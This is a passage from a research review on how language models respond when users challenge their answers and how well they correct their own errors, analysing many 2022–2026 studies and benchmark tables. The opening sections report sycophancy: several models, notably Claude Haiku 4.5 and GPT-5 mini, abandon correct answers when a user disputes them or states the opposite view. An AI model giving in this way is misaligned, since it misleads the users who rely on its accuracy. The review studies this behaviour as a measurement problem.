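GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same number of right answers but responded differently to being challenged. GPT-5.2 lost half of its right answers, net, when the user asked whether it was sure, and far fewer when the user said the answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected when asked whether it was sure, but its accuracy fell sharply when the user said the answer was wrong. The strongest model had the lowest harm rate under both challenges, but the weakest had the second-lowest when the user said the answer was wrong.

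The most detailed measurement, on eleven models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, confirms that different challenges affect different models most. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection. The model had to answer again both times, so the difference isolates the effect of the objection. One group of objections stated the opposite opinion, and another disputed the answer without proposing one. The table shows how many percentage points two of these objections added to the share of changed answers on 240 short moral cases.

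| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

How ten of the models ranked for changing their minds depended on whether the user proposed an alternative answer. Rankings with and without an alternative were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, while different wordings of the same kind of objection produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.88. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in three small open-weight models, where naming an answer in the objection raised the share of responses that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points.

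The moral cases have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or giving in. They counted a reply as recalculating if it contained at least three intermediate values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated in 15% of its replies when there was no objection. Under most of the polite objections, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Mild disagreement from the user increased how often the model gave up wrong answers by 65 percentage points more than it increased how often it gave up right ones.

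Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in when the user stated the opposite opinion. It changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and the objection made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. The same objection led another model to really review its answer, whereas Haiku gave in instead of reviewing. A count of changed answers would not show this difference.

### Size in models with known parameter counts

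Open-weight models allow a better test of whether parameter count determines how often a model keeps its answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered an MMLU question correctly. The prompt gave no sign that the user was displeased. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the one with 4 billion parameters abandoned 64% of its correct answers, compared with 39% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. But Llama-3.3, with 70 billion, abandoned 76%.

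Even the Qwen trend is hard to attribute to size, because the 35-billion-parameter version uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the smallest model in the comparison. All seven models gave up right answers more often when the prompt said they had written the opposing argument themselves, and deference to another person cannot explain that increase, which averaged 7 points.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model preferred the true answer to a false one, then added a line endorsing the false answer, for example from an expert or a confident user. A model switches to the false answer only if this pressure exceeds its initial preference. For example, a model with an initial preference of 3 units on their logarithmic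 scale would keep the true answer after a shift of 2 units but switch after a shift of 4.

Among models trained to follow instructions, larger versions gave way to pressure less often. From the smallest to the largest version in a family, the initial preference for the truth rose by a median of 7.7 units, while the shift caused by pressure fell by a median of 1.4. Larger models held out mainly because their initial preference for the truth was stronger. This preference also grew with size in models without instruction training, but their rate of giving way showed no clear trend. Below 7 billion parameters, instruction training did not reliably make models steadier, and where it made them less steady, the effect was often large.

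## Whether stronger models find and fix more of their own errors

In intrinsic self-correction, the model has no user objection to hint that something may be wrong, so it normally has to notice an error before it can repair it. A model that notices 60% of its errors and repairs half of those has a recovery rate of 30%, the same as a model that notices every error and repairs 30% of them. The recovery rate alone therefore cannot show whether noticing or repairing improves with capability.

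### Choosing among several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can tell their better answers from their worse ones. Each model answered the same question several times at temperature 0.7. The researchers scored one randomly chosen answer, which measures the model's ordinary accuracy. They then showed the model all its answers, asked it to pick the best one at temperature 0, and scored its pick. A model that recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them should score higher the second time.

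They ran 14 models on four benchmarks: GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores replies to open-ended instructions out of 10. The table gives the score from a random pick and, in brackets, how much the score changed when the model picked instead. Mixtral is a larger relative of Mistral 7B.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
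| Phi-3-mini | 77.9 (−0.2) | 22.1 (+0.7) | 26.3 (−0.2) | 7.33 (−0.08) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.6 (+1.3) | 58.8 (−3.4) | 61.1 (−0.4) | 7.39 (−0.20) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 (+1.1) | 67.1 (+2.1) | 65.7 (+0.4) | 7.74 (+0.17) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.6 (+0.7) | 79.9 (+0.2) | 77.4 (+1.7) | not tested |

Only two gains in the experiment were statistically significant, both on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 made one, and Llama-2 70B made the other, of 3.2 points. The paper gives the number of tests as 56, but GPT-4-Turbo was not tested on MT-Bench, so there were 55. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three significant results in that many tests.

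The significance tests on TriviaQA may have missed some real gains. The benchmark has 17,944 questions, so GPT-3.5's gain of 2.1 points is a net gain of about 377 right answers. That should give a p-value below 0.001 however the individual answers changed, but the paper reports 0.01. Llama-2 13B's gain of 1.4 points should also have been significant, but the paper reports that it wasn't. The researchers probably ran these tests on a smaller sample. The gains are still small, and GPT-3.5's final answers were wrong on 31% of the questions.

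### Does choosing improve with capability?

Jiang and colleagues report that stronger models tend to choose better, particularly among models of the same type. On GSM8K, this holds for the base versions of Llama-2, which have learned only to continue text. Their scores changed by −0.6 points with 7 billion parameters, 0.0 with 13 billion and +2.2 with 70 billion. In the chat versions, the change worsened as the models grew, from −2.8 to −5.5 to −5.9 points. The next table compares the weakest and strongest model of each group on all four benchmarks.

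| Models compared | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base, 7B → 70B | −0.6 → +2.2 | −16.9 → +3.2 | −4.7 → +0.5 | −0.09 → −0.12 |
| Llama-3 base, 8B → 70B | −3.6 → +1.1 | −2.3 → +1.1 | +0.2 → +0.8 | +0.06 → +0.14 |
| Llama-2 chat, 7B → 70B | −2.8 → −5.9 | −0.1 → −1.6 | +1.4 → +0.9 | −0.13 → −0.17 |
| Llama-3 instruct, 8B → 70B | +1.0 → +0.6 | +0.6 → +1.1 | −0.6 → −1.1 | +0.14 → +0.19 |
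| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4-Turbo | +1.1 → +0.7 | +2.1 → +0.2 | +0.4 → +1.7 | – |

The larger model did better in seven of eight comparisons between base models, but in only two of eight between chat or instruct models. GPT-4-Turbo did better than GPT-3.5 in one of three comparisons. The advantage of larger models therefore appears mainly in base models, which few people use directly.

Raw differences are hard to compare, however, because accurate models have less room to improve. GPT-4-Turbo could gain at most 6.4 points on GSM8K and gained 0.7, which is 11% of its possible gain, compared with 4% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for Mixtral. By this measure GPT-4-Turbo chose best, though its gain comes to only nine answers. The Llama-2 chat models lost 14%, 19% and 14% of their initial accuracy, so in relative terms the largest was no worse at choosing than the smallest.

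The plausibility of the wrong answers seems to matter more. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with cruder ones, such as the answer to a different question or a number 100 times too large, the models chose better, and on TriviaQA they beat the random pick by a wide margin. They could reject an absurd answer but not the kind of wrong answer they tend to produce.

A less capable model could also choose well. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model that solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems, gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, more than any of the 14 main models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training it to fill gaps in a text, rather than to continue it, helped. They add that its training data also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

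### Judging a single answer

A model reviewing its own work usually sees only one answer, without alternatives for comparison. Larger models have seemed to do better in this setting since the earliest experiments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) trained models of several sizes to criticise summaries, including their own. As model size increased, the summaries became harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise them improved faster.

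Stronger models' advantage in finding their own errors depends on the kind of error. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) tested several sizes of Google's PaLM-2 and found that larger versions judged their own GSM8K answers more accurately. On two other tasks, including TruthfulQA, every size did poorly. According to the paper, a second check can expose a calculation slip, but a false belief that caused a wrong answer will also mislead the check.

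More recent models can find some of their own errors even in very difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three strong models checked each step of their own solutions, and human annotators marked which steps were right. The models agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had gotten right. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a model that approves all ten agrees with the annotators on six, and it can agree on more only by rejecting more wrong steps than right ones. This measure therefore accounts for false alarms, but the experiment did not test weaker models on their own work for comparison.

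Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models each judge their own solutions and those of all the others. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but this relationship weakened or disappeared on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. As problems became harder, their own solutions were wrong more often, which led them to reject right answers.

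Noticing errors does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a multiple-choice test in which they had to pick the reasoning behind a given answer to a maths question. The researchers then showed each model its own choice as if another annotator had made it. The models changed wrong choices roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. The newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 lost 0.4 and 1.1 points. The models could tell, to some extent, which answers to change, but too often they failed to choose the right replacement.

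### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that weaker models correct their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. Li tested DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and collected each model's wrong solutions. In separate tests, the model either only had to say whether its solution was correct, or had to check the solution and correct any errors. Li also tried giving the model its own guess at where the error lay as a hint, and allowing up to three rounds of review.

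| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Judged wrong by the model | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Repaired in one review | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Repaired with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Repaired within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

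The headline result depends on five repairs by DeepSeek. Three more would have put it level with GPT-3.5. Li's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but with a hint DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, and it had the highest rate.

Li did not count false alarms, because the models reviewed only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 82% would be worthless if it had also rejected 82% of its right answers. The harm rate is missing too, so we cannot tell whether any of the models would have gained accuracy overall. DeepSeek made five repairs, so its accuracy would have fallen if it had spoiled six of its 470 right answers. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled up to 44 of its 332 right answers and still gained accuracy.

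Claude 3 Haiku's results show that a model can repair an error without noticing it. In a separate detection test, it judged only 15 of its solutions wrong, but it repaired 43, so at least 28 of the repaired solutions were ones it had not judged wrong. A request to check each step can lead a model to solve the problem again, and the second attempt may be better.

### The error-depth hypothesis

Li explains the lower repair rate with an error-depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Shallow errors are calculation slips, which a model can correct on a second look. Deep errors are misreadings of the problem or flaws in the reasoning, which checking the arithmetic won't reveal. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

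This evidence is weak. The models classified their own errors, including those they failed to recognise as errors. The classification may also cover very few cases. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from all 30 of its wrong solutions but would fit four, three and two out of nine, and the other two models' shares would fit eight errors each. Claude 3 Haiku also does not follow the predicted pattern, because only 37% of its errors were calculation errors, but it repaired slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

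The results over three rounds fit the hypothesis better. If the rounds were independent and each was as likely to succeed as the single review, GPT-3.5 would repair 61% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 64% and DeepSeek 42%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku came close, at 68% and 61%. DeepSeek repaired only 20%, so more reviews probably would not have fixed most of the errors its first review missed. Those errors may have been deeper, or the questions may just have been harder.

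### Each model's errors come from different questions

Recovery rates are hard to compare because each model reviews a different set of errors. A weak model fails on many ordinary questions that it could have solved on another try, while a strong model fails mostly on questions that are hard for it and remain hard on review. This selection effect can give the stronger model a lower recovery rate even if it is better at repairing every kind of error.

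The following example uses invented figures for a test with 800 ordinary and 200 hard questions.

| Questions | Weaker model: errors | Repaired | Stronger model: errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Hard | 150 | 15 (10%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| All | 350 | 95 (27%) | 120 | 22 (18%) |

The stronger model corrects a larger share of its errors on both easy and hard questions. Its overall correction rate is lower because five-sixths of its errors are on hard questions, compared with fewer than half of the weaker model's. The gap between 27% and 18% is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek in Li's experiment.

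To create training data for *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 correct several models' wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of Llama-2-70B's wrong solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, and 8.0% of its own (217 of 2,696).

An and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 seems to have particular trouble correcting its own errors because those errors came from more challenging questions. They also found that it was less successful at correcting errors on harder problems.

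A rough calculation with the models' MATH test scores supports them. GPT-4 solved 42.5% of the test problems, GPT-3.5 34.1% and Llama-2-70B 13.5%. At those rates, GPT-4 would fail on 575 of every 1,000 problems and Llama-2 on 865. Suppose Llama-2 failed on all the problems GPT-4 failed on and on 290 others. If GPT-4 repaired 8% of Llama-2's errors on the shared problems and all of its errors on the others, it would repair 336 of the 865, or 39%, which is very close to the 37.5% it achieved.

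The same calculation predicts a repair rate of 20% for GPT-3.5's errors, which accounts for most of the rise from 8.0% to 26.9%. The rest may arise because GPT-4 solved more of the problems that GPT-3.5 missed than this simple nesting assumes. It may also arise because models do have difficulty correcting their own reasoning. The scores come from the test problems and the repair rates from the training problems, so the calculation shows only that the selection effect is large enough to explain most of the difference.

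GPT-4 made all the corrections, so these figures do not show that weaker models are better at repairing their own errors. An and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 as the corrector and rated nearly half of the 20 corrections they examined by hand as poor. In a similar check of GPT-4, they rated four of 50 as poor.

### Testing depth on shared problems

The selection effect and the error-depth hypothesis both predict that a strong model's errors will be hard to repair, but their predictions differ when a weak and a strong model fail on the same problem. The two errors should be about equally hard to repair if only the selection effect applies, but the strong model's error should be harder to repair if strong models make deeper errors.

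Zhou and colleagues came close to this test when they measured how often judges rejected wrong solutions. They used only problems that each of the 15 models had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

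The control for difficulty is incomplete because the strong models' wrong solutions may still be concentrated among the harder of these problems. But Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that judges rejected, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

The solutions suggest a reason. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were visible on the surface, and these became rarer as capability rose. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that point, so its solution read as sound even though the answer was wrong.

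This is the best evidence for the error-depth hypothesis, though it concerns noticing errors rather than repairing them. It also means that capability both helps and hinders self-review, since a stronger model is a better judge but makes more convincing errors. To separate these effects, an experiment can give all models the same errors, as Tsui did in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by planting them in the models' answers.

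### When the model knows it was wrong

Oracle feedback tells a model when its answer is wrong, so the model doesn't have to notice the error itself. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, used this feedback with 43 logic-game questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model had to sort people or things into two groups under a set of rules and choose among five options.

After a wrong answer, Malik told the model that it had failed and asked it to identify its specific logical error and plan a new attempt. Malik then gave the model this reflection, without its original solution, and asked it to answer the question again. Malik had noticed that a model shown its old solution tended to repeat it.

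| Model | Initially right | Repaired | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 43 | 11 of 34 | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 19 of 43 | 11 of 24 | 46% |

This time the stronger model had the higher recovery rate, even though the selection effect should have worked against it. But the difference is small, because both models repaired 11 errors. Guessing among the four remaining options would have repaired 25% on average, or 8.5 of GPT-3.5's errors and 6 of GPT-4's. Guessing would match GPT-3.5's result about one time in five and GPT-4's about one time in fifty, so only GPT-4's result is good evidence of more than luck. Some of GPT-4's repairs may still have come from having a second try, since Malik did not test the models on a second attempt without a reflection.

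Whenever GPT-4 correctly identified its error in its reflection, it then gave the right answer. GPT-3.5's reflections referred to a specific faulty step in 43% of cases, but it repaired only 32% of its errors. In some cases it found the error but failed to correct it. Many of its other reflections were vague advice to check every condition more carefully.

Tao and colleagues found a similar ranking on a larger test of 709 four-option questions. After the models answered, the researchers told them which answers were wrong. Guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3% of the errors.

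| Model | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate when told |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 75.0% | 17.1% |

The three most accurate models had the highest recovery rates, but only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than guessing. The two weakest did much worse. They may have kept their answers despite being told they were wrong, or switched to another plausible wrong option. DeepSeek-R1 had only about 37 errors to correct, so its exact rate is uncertain.

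Recovery also rose with model size when a simulated user expressed doubt about answers to TriviaQA questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, report recovery rates that rose from 3.6% to 22.9% across five sizes of Qwen2.5, and from 9.7% to 33.3% across three sizes of Llama. But they kept only the questions where a simple text match found a right answer. A stricter grader, also a language model, then marked some of these answers wrong. Many of those were probably borderline, so some of the recoveries may be changes in the grading.

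### Why the rankings differ

Li found the lowest recovery rate in the strongest model, while Malik and Tao et al. found the highest rates in the strongest models. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Li asked models to correct any errors without telling them whether there were any, so a model that judged its solution correct would leave it unchanged. In a separate detection test, GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, and DeepSeek 57%. If each model repaired only errors it had detected, GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of the 137 it detected (33%) and DeepSeek 5 of 17 (29%). The two would then be about equally good at repair, and GPT-3.5's higher recovery rate would reflect its greater tendency to judge its own solutions wrong. This explanation does not apply to Claude 3 Haiku, which repaired more errors than it detected.

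The selection effect was also much stronger in Li's experiment. DeepSeek got only 30 questions wrong, 6% of the test. GPT-4 got more than half of Malik's questions wrong, and these probably included many that it could solve on a second attempt. The question format matters too. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule out one of five options on the LSAT, but on GSM8K it still has to work out the right number. Multiple choice may also have helped GPT-4 correct half of its MMLU errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where nobody told it which answers were wrong.

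## Open-weight models compared in 2026, and gains that come from answer format

Experiments with three or four models can give opposite rankings because one unusual model can change the order. In September 2026 Zhang published a much broader comparison of 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters. The models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and 2,246 questions from Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. A few models are missing from each benchmark, leaving 82 model-benchmark combinations.

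Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The largest gains were 27.6 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause and 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

### Which answers changed

Zhang reports how many answers changed for a few combinations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model.

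| Model and benchmark | Initially right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 230 of 1,319 | 44 | 381 | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,921 of 3,270 | 159 | 122 | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,049 of 1,319 | 44 | 130 | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 1,220 of 1,319 | 31 | 27 | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 |
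| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 1,441 of 2,246 | 49 | 213 | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows the base-rate effect within a single model. Its harm and recovery rates were almost the same on both benchmarks, but its accuracy fell from 92.5% on GSM8K and rose 7.3 points from 64.2% on Corr2Cause. The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate. The smaller model still gained far more, because it started with only 230 right answers.

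### Size, initial accuracy and net change

Neither size nor initial accuracy consistently predicts the net change across the three benchmarks. The rank correlation between initial accuracy and net change is 0.06 on BoolQ, 0.51 on GSM8K and −0.50 on Corr2Cause. Between parameter count and net change, it is 0.23, −0.05 and 0.09.

The base-rate effect should make the correlation with initial accuracy negative, as it is on Corr2Cause. The positive correlation on GSM8K comes partly from the eight DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 models, which were trained to write long reasoning. All eight started above 54%, and seven gained accuracy. Of the other 20 models, nine gained, nine lost and two did not change. Training and capability overlap too much on this benchmark to separate their effects.

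The negative correlation on Corr2Cause may have little to do with finding errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 84.77% before and after review, and Qwen3-4B started at the same score, probably because about 85% of the correct answers are "no" and these models always answered "no". After review, only two of the 26 models scored higher than 84.77%, by half a point at most. Under the review prompt, models had to correct an answer that the premises did not justify, which favours "no". A model that had answered "yes" too often could therefore gain many points by answering "no" more often. This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it would account for Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%.

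The next table gives the net change in percentage points for the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Family | Sizes | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | −8.5 → +0.2 | −0.8 → +0.1 | 0.0 → +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | −1.0 → −1.1 | +25.5 → +0.6 | 0.0 → −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B → 27B | −0.9 → −0.2 | −12.1 → +1.0 | −2.8 → 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B → 32B | −0.7 → +1.7 | 0.0 → +1.3 | +8.6 → 0.0 |
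| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen versions | 7B → 32B | −3.0 → −0.8 | +5.5 → +3.1 | +11.2 → +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama versions | 8B → 70B | −1.8 → −0.2 | +4.7 → +1.6 | – |

The larger model had the better net change in five of six families on BoolQ, three of six on GSM8K and two of five on Corr2Cause. The trend is clearest for Qwen2.5 on BoolQ, where the loss shrank from 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 6.0 at 14 billion and 0.7 at 32 billion, and became a small gain at 72 billion.

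The comparison also includes descendants of Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. The table gives their initial accuracy in percent, with the net change in brackets.

| Model | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 82.3 (−0.6) | 87.3 (+1.4) | 80.8 (−6.1) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 84.1 (−9.5) | 95.5 (+0.5) | 74.0 (+4.3) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 88.0 (−0.6) | 92.5 (−0.3) | 64.2 (+7.3) |
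| Mixtral 8x22B | 89.1 (+0.1) | 25.1 (−0.5) | 83.6 (+1.7) |
| Devstral 2 123B | 91.4 (−60.9) | 39.2 (0.0) | 78.1 (−38.0) |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a further-trained version of Phi-4-reasoning and the same size, yet one of the two lost 9.5 points on BoolQ and the other lost 0.6. Devstral 2, a Mistral AI coding model, had the highest initial accuracy on BoolQ and the lowest after review, 30.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so bad judgement alone is unlikely to explain this result. The scoring program probably could not read many of the revised answers and counted them as wrong.

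### A rule for when to review

All five of Zhang's review prompts, each worded differently, lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the neutral prompt's lead over the two that encouraged models to keep their answers may be due to chance. In a closer analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, reconsidering often lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

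Reviewing only some answers might avoid the damage if a prompt cannot prevent it. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a review, based on features of the initial answer such as the model's confidence. Reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. The selective reviews corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong.

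Selection worked less well elsewhere. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier gained nothing, although reviewing every answer added 27.6 points. For each model and benchmark, Zhang also recorded a choice between never reviewing, always reviewing and using the classifier. In ten of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy lowered accuracy. Training the classifier also requires questions with known answers. Zhang could not confirm for every result that the test questions were kept out of tuning, and calls these results exploratory.

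### How the scoring rule changes the result

The procedure differed between models. Some models gave a new answer directly. Others had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and a rule then determined the revised answer. The reasoning models wrote out their reasoning and then received a short extra prompt for the answer. Temperature and length limits also varied.

Zhang could check the original records for only two GSM8K runs. In one, Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The rule explains this stability, since the model replied KEEP for 869 problems and the rule kept the initial answer by default for another 432. In the other run, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 initial answers and 546 revised ones. It repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31 under a limit that often made it answer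 before it had finished thinking.

The scoring rule can affect accuracy more than the review does. The table compares three models' accuracy on GSM8K under the KEEP/CHANGE rule with their accuracy when the program scored the new answer directly.

| Model | Initial accuracy | With the KEEP/CHANGE rule | New answer scored directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
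| Olmo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |

Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell either by 0.8 points or to zero, depending on the rule. It attempted 664 changes that the program could not carry out. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results but fell from about 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate set of runs. Zhang could not establish how the two are related and warns against treating the drop as evidence about the main run.

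### Splitting a gain into content and format

A program that scores free text first has to find the answer in it. If a model runs out of tokens or leaves out the required marker, the program finds no answer and counts the response as wrong. A review gives the model another chance to state its answer in a form the program can read. If the second answer is readable and right, the usual count records this format repair as a corrected error, even if the model had the right answer all along.

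Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the net change into three parts to separate such cases from real changes of answer:

net change = content + format gains − format losses

The content part covers questions where both answers are readable. It is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the total number of questions. A format gain is an unreadable initial answer whose revision is readable and right. A format loss is a right initial answer whose revision is unreadable. If both answers are unreadable, both count as wrong, so the score doesn't change.

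For example, suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gets 130 right and 40 wrong, and the program cannot read the other 30 answers. The reported initial accuracy is 65%. The review then has these effects.

| Initial answer | Revised answer | Questions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| readable, wrong | readable, right | 3 | +1.5 points |
| readable, right | readable, wrong | 5 | −2.5 points |
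| unreadable | readable, right | 20 | +10 points |
| readable, right | unreadable | 4 | −2 points |

The 7-point rise in accuracy, to 72%, overstates how well self-correction works. The content part of the change is −1 point, because the model spoiled more readable answers than it repaired. The usual recovery rate, 23 repairs out of 70 errors (33%), is also misleading, because the model repaired only 3 of the 40 wrong answers that the program could read at the start.

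The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't prove what caused each change. A model whose first answer was cut off may not have reached a conclusion, and the review may have given it the space to finish. The model would then have benefited from writing more, but it would not have corrected a mistake. Chen and colleagues also point out that the review helps determine which questions have two readable answers, so these questions are not a neutral sample.

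### How repairing the prompts changed the results

Chen and colleagues found the problem in their own experiment, which tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 4 12B. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and multiple-choice questions, though not every model did every task. All models ran at temperature 0 and reviewed each answer up to twice, with a prompt to fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer.

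The original prompts showed the required format with a placeholder, which the models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The review prompt also encouraged them to rework the whole problem, and they often ran out of tokens before stating an answer. The researchers replaced the placeholder with a worked example, asked for short reviews and raised the token limits. The table shows the net change and its content part, in percentage points, for the eight combinations they ran with both the original and revised setups. ARC is a multiple-choice science test.

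| Model and task | Original prompts: net change | Content | Repaired prompts: net change | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −9.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.3 | +8.0 | −2.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 | −5.3 |
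| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

The 4B model lost 6.8 points on GSM8K with the original prompts and gained 1.0 with the repaired ones, while the content part of the change stayed at −0.3. With the original prompts, the revised answers, rather than the initial ones, were often unreadable, so a researcher could have concluded that self-review harms this model's reasoning. Most of the answers that were still unreadable with the repaired prompts were initial ones, which made the gain look like self-correction.

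The sign of the net change reversed in four of the eight combinations. The content part was −9.0 points for the 2B model on GSM8K with the original prompts, and it moved from +4.4 to −4.7 for the 0.8B model on ARC. Chen and colleagues' description of the content part as small and stable throughout therefore doesn't fit every row. The ARC figure may be a reading error, because the original program sometimes picked a stray letter out of unfinished reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

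### An apparent advantage of size

With the repaired prompts, larger Qwen3.5 models gained more from review on MMLU. Most of that advantage came from format.

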